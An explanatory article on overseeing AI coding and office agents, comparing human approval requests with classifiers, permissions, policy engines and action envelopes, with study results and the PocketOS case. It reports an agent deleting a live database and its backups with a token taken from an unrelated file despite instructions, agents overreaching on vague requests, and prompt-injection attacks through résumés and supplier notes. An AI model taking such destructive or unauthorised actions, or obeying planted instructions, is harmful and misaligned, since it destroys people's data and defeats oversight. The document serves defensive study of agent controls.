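To measure accuracy, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

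The human reviewers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model called a classifier checks actions in the user's place. It blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also provides figures for where the two disagreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
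| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. A second check helps less when it fails on the same cases as the first, as with relays that share a settings error.

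Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could a difference between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

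The study has several limits. Anthropic was assessing its own product and published the results as it made auto mode the default for most subscribers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company depends on the system. The 89 percent figure also doesn't account for safe commands that the classifier blocks, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic measured the rate of blocked safe commands separately.

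Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because a model rather than a person graded the harm.

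The gap in the tester study is wide enough that these limits probably do not reverse the result for people who click through requests. The result may not apply to careful experts. Anthropic acknowledged in its earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

### Automation bias and missing information

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its work too little. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people on tasks such as choosing a job candidate with an agent's help. An attacker had compromised the agent, for instance through a hidden note in a résumé, so that it misled its user. Only 8.6 percent of participants noticed anything wrong, although about three quarters had felt confident they could recognize AI risks. In some scenarios specialists did worse than other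 people, because they paid attention to the agent's process rather than its output.

Programmers have similar trouble with finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the supplied checks did not detect. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not have revealed the problem. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

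Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of these defects and beginners 17 percent, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect.

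Reviewers can also miss a danger because the request contains no evidence of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy full invoice records into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems safe to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file.

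Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers requests in four formats, with 20 people for each.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
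| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, which should have kept reviewers more alert than on a normal working day. Even in the best format, they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Better requests also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), one participant said they would rather do the task alone than check every step. But if users check only at the end, they may have to redo everything that followed an early mistake.

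### Plans and rules set in advance

Reviewing a plan has clear advantages because the user reads it once, before the work starts, and can compare it with what they wanted. But the higher rejection rate for plans does not prove people judge them well.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people supervising an agent on everyday tasks such as making payments and booking flights. Many participants trusted flawed plans that looked plausible. When they could edit plans, they improved one that contained an error but often made good ones worse. In 235 of the 717 cases where the agent had a plan of the highest quality, it still carried out the plan incorrectly. Current agents are much more capable, so that failure rate is out of date, but approving a plan still does not check the actions that follow. Yet experienced developers sometimes treat a plan as a "faithful proxy"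 for what an agent will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Sharma et al., 2026).

Prompting people to think harder about a plan has had mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Participants who had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who had to imagine changing one of its steps, but neither group differed reliably from people who got no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate judgments than no questions.

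Users can also set limits before the agent starts, which is closer to an action envelope. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

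| How participants gave permission | Actions beyond the task that they or the system blocked |
|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% |
| Let a model handle some actions and ask about the rest | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 39.6% |

The rules did worst because most of them only required the assistant to ask first. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond the task, participants approved two thirds of those actions. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private data, although that rule would have prevented every unwanted use of it without blocking any necessary action.

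These results show that people are reluctant to commit to rules for broad categories of action before they know which cases will arise. Yan's participants had two examples of each kind of action to go on, whereas the engineers who approve a grid scheme have months of studies. The results do not count against firm limits, since every "never" rule worked as written. Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so people's sense of control is not a reliable measure of how well they are protected.

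People who approved each action in Yan's experiment did far better than Anthropic's testers. They had only 18 decisions, with plain descriptions of each action, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task. Many of the actions that went beyond it were minor, so the two rates measure different things. But the contrast suggests that a person's catch rate depends heavily on how many requests they see, how clear those requests are and how many are bad.

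Another option is to derive limits from a user's past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. If a tired user approves 20 file deletions without reading them, a rule based on those approvals would make the mistake permanent. The paper also distinguishes rejecting an action from rejecting an approach. A user who refuses one deletion command may want the agent to keep the file, or may only want it to use a different command.

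### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Most of the story comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, wrote while the data were still missing.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when its login details did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a key that lets software act on an account) that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. Crane says a single command deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, despite written instructions not to take destructive actions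 unless the user asked.

Crane also quotes a "confession" in which the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model's later explanation is newly generated text and not a record of how it chose the action.

Railway, which hosted the database, confirmed the main technical facts through its employee Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was valid, and Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. The same deletion on Railway's website would have taken effect only after 48 hours.

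The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have limited the token. Crane had created it to manage web domains and says that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that this token covered the whole account and that PocketOS could have chosen one limited to a single project or environment, but admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit which operations it allows. A staging-only token would have prevented this deletion, but one for managing domains on the live system might still have been able to delete the database.

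PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway turned out to have separate disaster backups offsite. It recovered the data after two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The article also reports that many people online blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with critical work. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive contacted Crane. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

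Crane describes no request for approval, so the case does not show a reviewer missing a danger. A request might not have helped much, because the command identified the volume by a code and not as the live database. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as typing the volume's name. That would help if the name showed that the volume held the live database. A delay before deletion works even if nobody reads a request carefully, as long as somebody notices the loss within 48 hours, and Crane noticed within minutes.

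### Which changes still need a person

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people missed 86 percent of dangerous commands in one study. A developer may have information that a classifier lacks, such as which database customers are using today. A short delay also does little harm compared with an irreversible loss.

The cost threshold for relays can be adapted to show when a request is worthwhile. Suppose that interrupting someone costs 1 unit and a dangerous action does 1,000 units of harm. Let R be the probability that the action is dangerous and d the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops. Leaving aside the cost of rejecting a safe action, a request prevents R × d × 1,000 units of harm on average, so it is worth making when

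R > 1 / (1,000 × d)

A reviewer who stops 60 percent of dangerous actions is worth asking when the probability of danger is above about 0.17 percent. That threshold rises to 0.74 percent for a reviewer who stops 13.6 percent and to 2 percent for one who stops 5 percent. Unnecessary requests take time, and if they make the reviewer less attentive, they also reduce the value of the requests that matter.

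This is a good argument for reserving approval for a few serious actions. Asking less often is probably not enough, since Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The request should also state what the action will change and whether anyone can undo it, and go to someone who knows the system and has time to check. None of these experiments tested experts who received rare, well-explained requests about their own live systems, so the catch rate in this most important case is unknown.

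### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
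- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The human oversight measures required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The second check adds less if both people trust the system too readily.

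Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a provider could offer a stop button and training on automation bias without showing that reviewers notice dangerous actions. Training alone may not help much, since Li and colleagues found that people who were aware of the risks often failed to protect themselves.

Whether Article 14 applies depends mainly on how people use a system. An ordinary coding agent is usually not high-risk, but AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

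## How action limits for AI agents are built and enforced

Developers can stop an AI agent's action at several points, and a request for approval is only one of them. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete old orders from a test database. The language model has no direct access to the database, so it produces a tool call, which is text naming a command and its target. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the command and returns the result. Six kinds of check may apply to the deletion before it reaches the database.

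| Check | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The harness blocks it if the target is on a list of live databases |
| Policy engine (separate software that applies set rules) | The engine blocks it unless the agent has already completed a backup |
| Classifier | A second AI model blocks it if the user's request does not seem to cover it |
| Request to a person | The harness waits until someone approves or rejects it |
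| Isolated environment | The command fails because the agent's computer has no network route to the database |
| Missing credentials | The database refuses it because the agent's key only allows reading |

Few agents have all six checks, and the order varies. Isolation and missing credentials can stop a deletion without anyone judging whether it is right. For example, a key limited to the test system would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. But they also block deletions that would be right, and Anthropic notes that someone has to reconfigure an isolated environment for each new capability. Classifiers and people can consider what the user meant, but they make mistakes. It therefore makes sense to use credentials and isolation to block whatever the task never needs, and to have classifiers and people judge the rest.

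Developers can buy or download many of these tools. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) mentions Sandlock, which uses standard Linux features to restrict an agent's code, and NVIDIA's OpenShell, which limits access to local files, credentials and outside networks. The paper calls an application's permitted range of behaviour its "behavioral envelope". People define this envelope in a specification, and software outside the agent enforces it.

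An approval can go out of date before the agent uses it. For example, a person might approve a $500 payment to a supplier before the agent changes the amount or the company changes its rules. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the decisive check at the last point where software can still refuse the action. The design ties each approval to the exact final action, checks the conditions again when the agent uses the approval, and allows only one use. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval succeeded. Wu and colleagues, who include employees of a security company, acknowledge that the check does not establish that the user wanted the action or that every route to the account passes through the check.

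Several parties may also set rules for the same action. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a framework in which the agent's formal permissions, its owner's rules and the rules of the website or service each produce a verdict, and the strictest one applies. If an agent may issue refunds of up to $200, a manager's approval can satisfy a rule that requires review, but it cannot authorize a $500 refund.

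Most designs block the action if the check breaks down. Blocking is a fallback in the Simplex architecture's sense only when doing nothing is safe. It is safe to delay a deletion, but it may not be safe to delay shutting an intruder out of a network.

### Why an instruction in a prompt enforces nothing

Developers often write limits into the agent's instructions, for example "never delete live data". This makes the model less likely to request a deletion, but if it does, the instruction does not stop the harness from carrying it out. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) compares instructions with permissions by looking at paths, the sequences of steps an agent might take. An instruction makes bad paths less likely, while withholding a permission removes every path that needs it.

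The difference between telling an agent not to delete live data and giving it a key that cannot do so grows with the number of tasks. Suppose the instruction reduces the chance of a deletion from 1 in 100 tasks to 1 in 10,000. A company that runs 50,000 tasks should still expect five deletions. If the agent's key cannot delete live data, the company should expect none, provided the key is set up correctly and the agent has no other key.

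An agent may skip a check that it has to call for itself. Kaptein and colleagues call this voluntary compliance, and reserve "enforced" for designs in which no action can run without passing the check. A similar problem affects A2AS, an industry framework that puts security rules into the model's own context. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framework's designers acknowledge the model may misread the rules or follow them only in part.

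Instructions are still useful because an agent that rarely proposes forbidden actions wastes less time on blocked calls and depends less on the checks being perfect. But developers should not count an instruction as one of the limits when they work out the worst an agent could do.

### Limits that depend on earlier actions

A sequence of actions can be harmful even if each step is harmless on its own. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a company's salary database and send email to outside addresses. Reading the salaries to calculate a budget is fine, and so is emailing a supplier about a delivery. But if the agent reads the salaries and then emails a supplier, the email may contain salary data.

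Ordinary permissions cannot express this limit. They could prevent the leak only by forbidding the agent to read the database or to send outside email, and it needs to do both for its work. A filter that checks emails for salary figures might catch some leaks, but it has no record of which data the agent has read. The company wants to block outside email only after the agent has read salaries, so the software must keep a record of what the agent has done.

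Kaptein and colleagues write such a rule as a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, P is the list of steps it has completed, s is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary permissions are the special case in which the function depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action. An instruction in a prompt does not fit the formula because it does not evaluate anything.

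One rule compares the most sensitive data the agent has read with the top of a sensitivity scale. Salaries, for example, might rate 8 out of 10.

| Steps so far | Proposed action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read the salary database | 0 |
| None | Email a supplier | 0 |
| Emailed a supplier | Read the salary database | 0 |
| Read the salary database | Email a supplier | 0.8 |

The last two rows contain the same two actions in a different order. Only the last can leak salaries, so the software has to record the order as well as the actions.

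If several rules apply, the policy engine combines their scores:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) …

Adding a second rule that scores 0.1 gives v = 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82, which is the probability of breaking at least one rule if the rules are independent. If both rules depend on the same fact, the true probability may be closer to 0.8. The scores are also rough, because a sensitivity rating of 8 out of 10 does not mean that 80 percent of such emails leak data. Kaptein and colleagues list calibration as an open problem, and their paper is a conceptual framework without experiments.

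For most rules, the software can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps and whether a person has approved anything, instead of rereading the whole history before each action. The shared record matters when two agents together do what neither may do alone. At a bank, one agent might read confidential details of a merger and then delegate a task to an agent on the trading side. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a record covering both can reveal the problem.

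An engine that checks such a rule before the email goes out can prevent the leak, but one that reads the logs afterwards can only report it. Companies may have to rely on logs when another firm runs the agent and offers no way to intercept its actions.

Many available defences still judge tool calls one at a time, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). It cites STAC, a set of attacks that chain individually harmless calls, with success rates above 90 percent. Newer systems consider the sequence of calls. *VIGIL* (2026), for example, presents rules that look like ordinary access rules but apply to the whole run, so they can require one action to come before another.

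### How Anthropic's auto mode decides

Auto mode in Claude Code combines fixed rules with a classifier. Anthropic described the design and its error rates in March 2026. It sorts actions into three groups:

1. The harness allows some actions outright, such as reading and searching files. Users can add narrow rules of their own, but auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let almost any code run.
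2. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because version control (software that records every change) lets the user review them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the creation of further agents.

The grouping keeps the classifier away from actions that are harmless or easy to inspect afterwards, so routine editing involves no extra delay.

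The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier that a bad action is justified. It removes the results because they may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. So if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

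When Anthropic tested other inputs, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at recognizing overreach. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

More than 20 default rules list what the classifier should block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs or sending out internal data. The classifier also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

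A separate program scans tool results for hostile instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning to what the agent reads. The warning can only influence the agent, so the classifier enforces the limits on its actions.

### The two stages and their errors

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it would block an action, the second stage evaluates the same information using step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic measured both kinds of error: blocking actions that should be allowed and allowing actions that should be blocked.

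| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only actions that the first stage wanted to block. It can release actions that were wrongly blocked, but it can also release harmful ones, and it cannot catch anything the first stage allowed. Both stages must agree before an action is blocked, as in a two-of-two relay arrangement.

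Whether the second stage is worth using depends on how common and how harmful overreach is. Suppose one in 1,000 checked actions is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. By the reasoning behind the cost threshold for relays, it does more good than harm unless letting through a dangerous action is at least 780 times as bad as a false block. A false block usually just makes the agent retry once. Overwriting a scratch file is nowhere near 780 times as bad as a retry, but deleting a live database could easily be more than 780 times as bad.

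The 17 percent figure represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. More information about commands would not fix this, because the difficulty is in determining how much a short, informal request permits. A careful user reviewing the same action would at least know what they had meant.

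When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the session ends. The limit stops an agent that keeps trying to do something it isn't allowed to do, but false blocks count towards it too. If false blocks occurred independently at a rate of 0.4 percent, they would reach 20 after about 5,000 checked actions on average. At the first stage's rate of 8.5 percent, they would reach 20 after only about 235, so long tasks would often stop unnecessarily.

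Anthropic had changed the system by August 2026. The classifier now blocks some actions, such as sending secrets outside, even if the user asks for them in auto mode. It also receives facts it previously lacked, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks before and after some of these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the results don't show whether the 17 percent rate for real overreach has improved.

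Another test provides little evidence of how well auto mode blocks attacks, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of them even with permission checks switched off. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in material the agent would read. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09 percent succeeded against the latest models without permission checks.

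### Languages for writing the rules

A written rule gives the same answer each time for the same facts, and people can read it before the agent starts, whereas nobody can work out in advance everything a classifier will allow. Researchers have developed several languages for writing such rules.

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), gives each rule a trigger, a check and a response. For example, a bank transfer might trigger a check of whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, a request to the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a prepared action or prompt the model to reconsider.

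Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), lists the tools an agent may use and the permitted values for each, and blocks everything else by default. A language model writes the list from the user's task and revises it as the agent learns more. A separate program called a solver checks whether each revision would allow anything new. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect at once, and someone has to approve the rest. In tests, only 6 percent of revisions needed approval.

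Sapien, described by Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google, writes rules for sequences of actions. If a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", a simple list of permitted tools would have to include payments, and would then allow any amount to anyone. Sapien can first allow the agent only to view past transactions, and then allow it to pay someone who appears there the amount that person sent. If the task is to work through a to-do list, Sapien allows the agent to open the list, then writes the remaining rules based on its contents.

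LeanGuard, by Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), also takes past actions into account. Its designers wrote the checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it applies its rules exactly as they are formally defined. The proof does not cover mistakes in the rules themselves or false information about the customer's account.

The table compares each system with the same agents running without it.

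| System and test | Harm without → with limits | Tasks completed without → with limits |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot tasks | Hazardous tasks carried out: up to 79% → 0% | Safe tasks: 58.6% → 54.3% |
| Progent, everyday office tasks with planted instructions | Successful attacks: 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Sapien, 97 everyday office tasks, attacker controls the agent | Attacks still possible: 100% → 5–7% | 1 to 5 fewer |
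| Sapien, long tasks, attacker controls the agent | Attacks still possible: 100% → 15–38% | Within 4% on the full set |
| LeanGuard, customer service without an attacker | Forbidden actions carried out: at least 33 → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, direct attacks, agent may only read | Successful attacks: 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, even where the tasks are the same, because the tests differ. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on a benchmark called AgentDojo by planting hostile instructions and counting how often the agent carried them out, so an attack could fail because the model ignored it. Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on the same benchmark, but they assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the rules left any way to reach the attacker's goal. Sapien's test is harder to pass and measures only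 the rules.

In Sapien's tests on long tasks, one model faced 212 attacks and the other three faced 40 each, so the results mix different sample sizes. Sapien's rules still prevented about twice as many attacks on these tasks as lists of permitted tools did. This supports using rules based on the sequence of actions, but even the best result left 15 percent of the attacks possible.

LeanGuard's two rows show that limits reduce task completion much more when they don't fit the task. In customer service, the small drop in completed tasks could be due to chance. In the read-only test, the agents could not change any records, so they failed most tasks that required a change. Phone-company tasks in the same test rarely required one, and the agents completed about 75 percent of them with or without the guard, while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. The overall drop in completion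 from 53.1 to 12.5 percent therefore came mainly from forbidding changes that many tasks needed.

AgentSpec's best-known result, that it stops over 90 percent of unsafe code, excludes two of the 25 categories of risky instructions tested. The researchers gave a coding agent 750 of these instructions, and it tried to run code in 422 cases. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of those, or 79 percent. The figure rises to 91 percent without the two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs themselves and let 58 run because they judged them harmless. A busy user reviewing the same programs would probably catch less, given the results of Anthropic's tester study.

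### Delay, mistakes and recovery

Checking written rules adds little delay. Wang and colleagues measured about 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate a rule's conditions, in runs that averaged 10 to 25 seconds. Joshi and colleagues report under 10 milliseconds per decision for their prototype, AgenticRei, on a single computer. Delays are longer when a rule calls on a person or another model. Sapien calls a language model twice to write its rules, but it does so before the agent starts. A fixed rule can therefore meet many deadlines too short for human approval, if people have prepared it in time.

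The quality of the rules is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model, o1, to write AgentSpec rules from examples. By reported recall, the rules caught 87 percent of the risky code in new cases, but only about 71 percent of the robot hazards. Some were also too crude. One rule, meant to prevent spills, banned all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a plant. Newer models are much more capable, but a model that writes rules before the task starts still has to guess what the agent will find. One of Sapien's rules was written for a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", but the booking system listed it as "London Luxury", so the rule blocked a legitimate action.

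*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier version of Progent because its guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, and hostile text could influence the model that revises those rules. The solver now detects any revision that adds permissions, but someone still has to refuse the bad ones. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every revision automatically to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate still fell to 1.0 percent, and to zero when a careful person reviewed the rules.

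A blocked agent may also need help to finish its task. With LeanGuard, agents told only that a call had failed often repeated it. When the guard's message also identified the broken rule and suggested a remedy, such as asking the customer to confirm, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of blocked actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a similar system that responds to a blocked call by suggesting corrected values or a step that must come first.

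Checking an agent's actions can increase the number of tasks it completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found this using short programs that examine a proposed action and the current database before anything changes. An agent that makes a forbidden change may damage the data without noticing and then be unable to finish. Blocking the change lets the agent try something else.

### Which goals software can enforce at run time

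Even a perfect policy engine can apply only rules that someone can state precisely. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes six questions for deciding whether a rule belongs at this point:

- Must the harm be prevented before the action happens?
- Can software observe the necessary facts beforehand?
- Can someone write the rule precisely?
- Does applying it need little social or ethical judgement?
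- Would a mistake be hard to undo?
- Will the records show clearly what the control did?

The more often the answer is yes, the better the rule suits enforcement at run time. Koch applies the questions to an agent that buys supplies for a company.

| Goal | Can software enforce it at run time? | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Order only from approved suppliers | Yes | Check the supplier's number before each order |
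| Get human approval for purchases above €5,000 | Yes | Hold the order until someone approves it |
| Use only the systems needed for purchasing | Largely | Issue limited credentials beforehand and check each use |
| Rank suppliers fairly | No | Careful design, audits and human review |
| Make every change traceable | Partly | Record each action and review the records later |

Koch offers this as a design method and has not tested it on working agents, but it explains why fairness is much harder to enforce than a spending limit. Software can check whether a price exceeds €5,000. It could also require the agent to obtain three quotes, which might make the ranking fairer, but the agent could still favour one supplier for a bad reason. A company that enforced only the three-quote rule would have replaced fairness with something easier to measure.

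Checks on tool calls also miss harm caused by what the agent says. An agent may not need any tool to give dangerous medical advice. In LeanGuard's tests on customer service and travel, attacks that worked through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2 percent of guarded runs, compared with 41.0 percent without the guard. Preventing these attacks requires checking the reply, and deciding whether advice is harmful usually takes more judgement than deciding whether a supplier is on a list.

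Duties that arise after an action are also difficult to enforce. A company might require an agent to record each use of sensitive data within 60 seconds. The policy engine can block the agent from reading the data, but it cannot force the agent to record the use afterward. AgenticRei sets a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. Where the order doesn't matter, the company can require the record first, which software can enforce by refusing access until the record exists.

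## Applying the grid's tests to an AI agent

Software can easily enforce a €5,000 purchasing limit because it only has to check one number for each purchase. An agent that stops computer outages from spreading is harder to limit. It may have only seconds to act, and a wrong diagnosis can cause another outage. Engineers who design remedial action schemes (RAS) face much the same problem, and some recent work on AI agents makes the comparison explicitly.

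*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems need more explicit constraints as they gain autonomy. It describes the power grid as the sector that already works this way, because grid planners prepare for specified failures rather than for an average day. The paper recommends putting AI proposals for the grid through the same checks, with fallbacks that range from cautious changes in generation to load shedding. It is conceptual and does not test the idea on a working agent.

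Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, apply similar reasoning to an AI system that defends a substation against hackers. They call it a "governance latency gap" when safe operation requires action sooner than a person can authorize it. In their proposal, people set a "bounded autonomy envelope" at the design stage, the system chooses among the permitted responses, and investigators later reconstruct its decisions from logs. They acknowledge that the scenario is stylized and that most real systems still follow predefined rules.

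The idea also appears in work on other equipment. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) uses the phrase "constrained action envelope" for agents that repair computer networks. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that looks after the electrical systems of a vehicle fleet and may carry out pre-approved actions "within a narrow envelope".

### An invented envelope for 300 servers

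In this invented example, an online shop has 300 servers and needs 270 at its busiest hour, which leaves 30 spare. Occasionally a server receives a corrupted record and starts to return errors. The servers copy records to one another, so each faulty server passes the fault to one more every minute, and the number of faulty servers doubles each time. An on-call engineer answers an alert in five minutes.

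The company wants an AI agent to contain these faults by isolating servers. Isolation cuts a server off from customers and the other servers but leaves it running with its data intact.

| Part of the envelope | In the example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A server returns errors for 10 seconds and its records fail an integrity check |
| Permitted action | Isolate that server |
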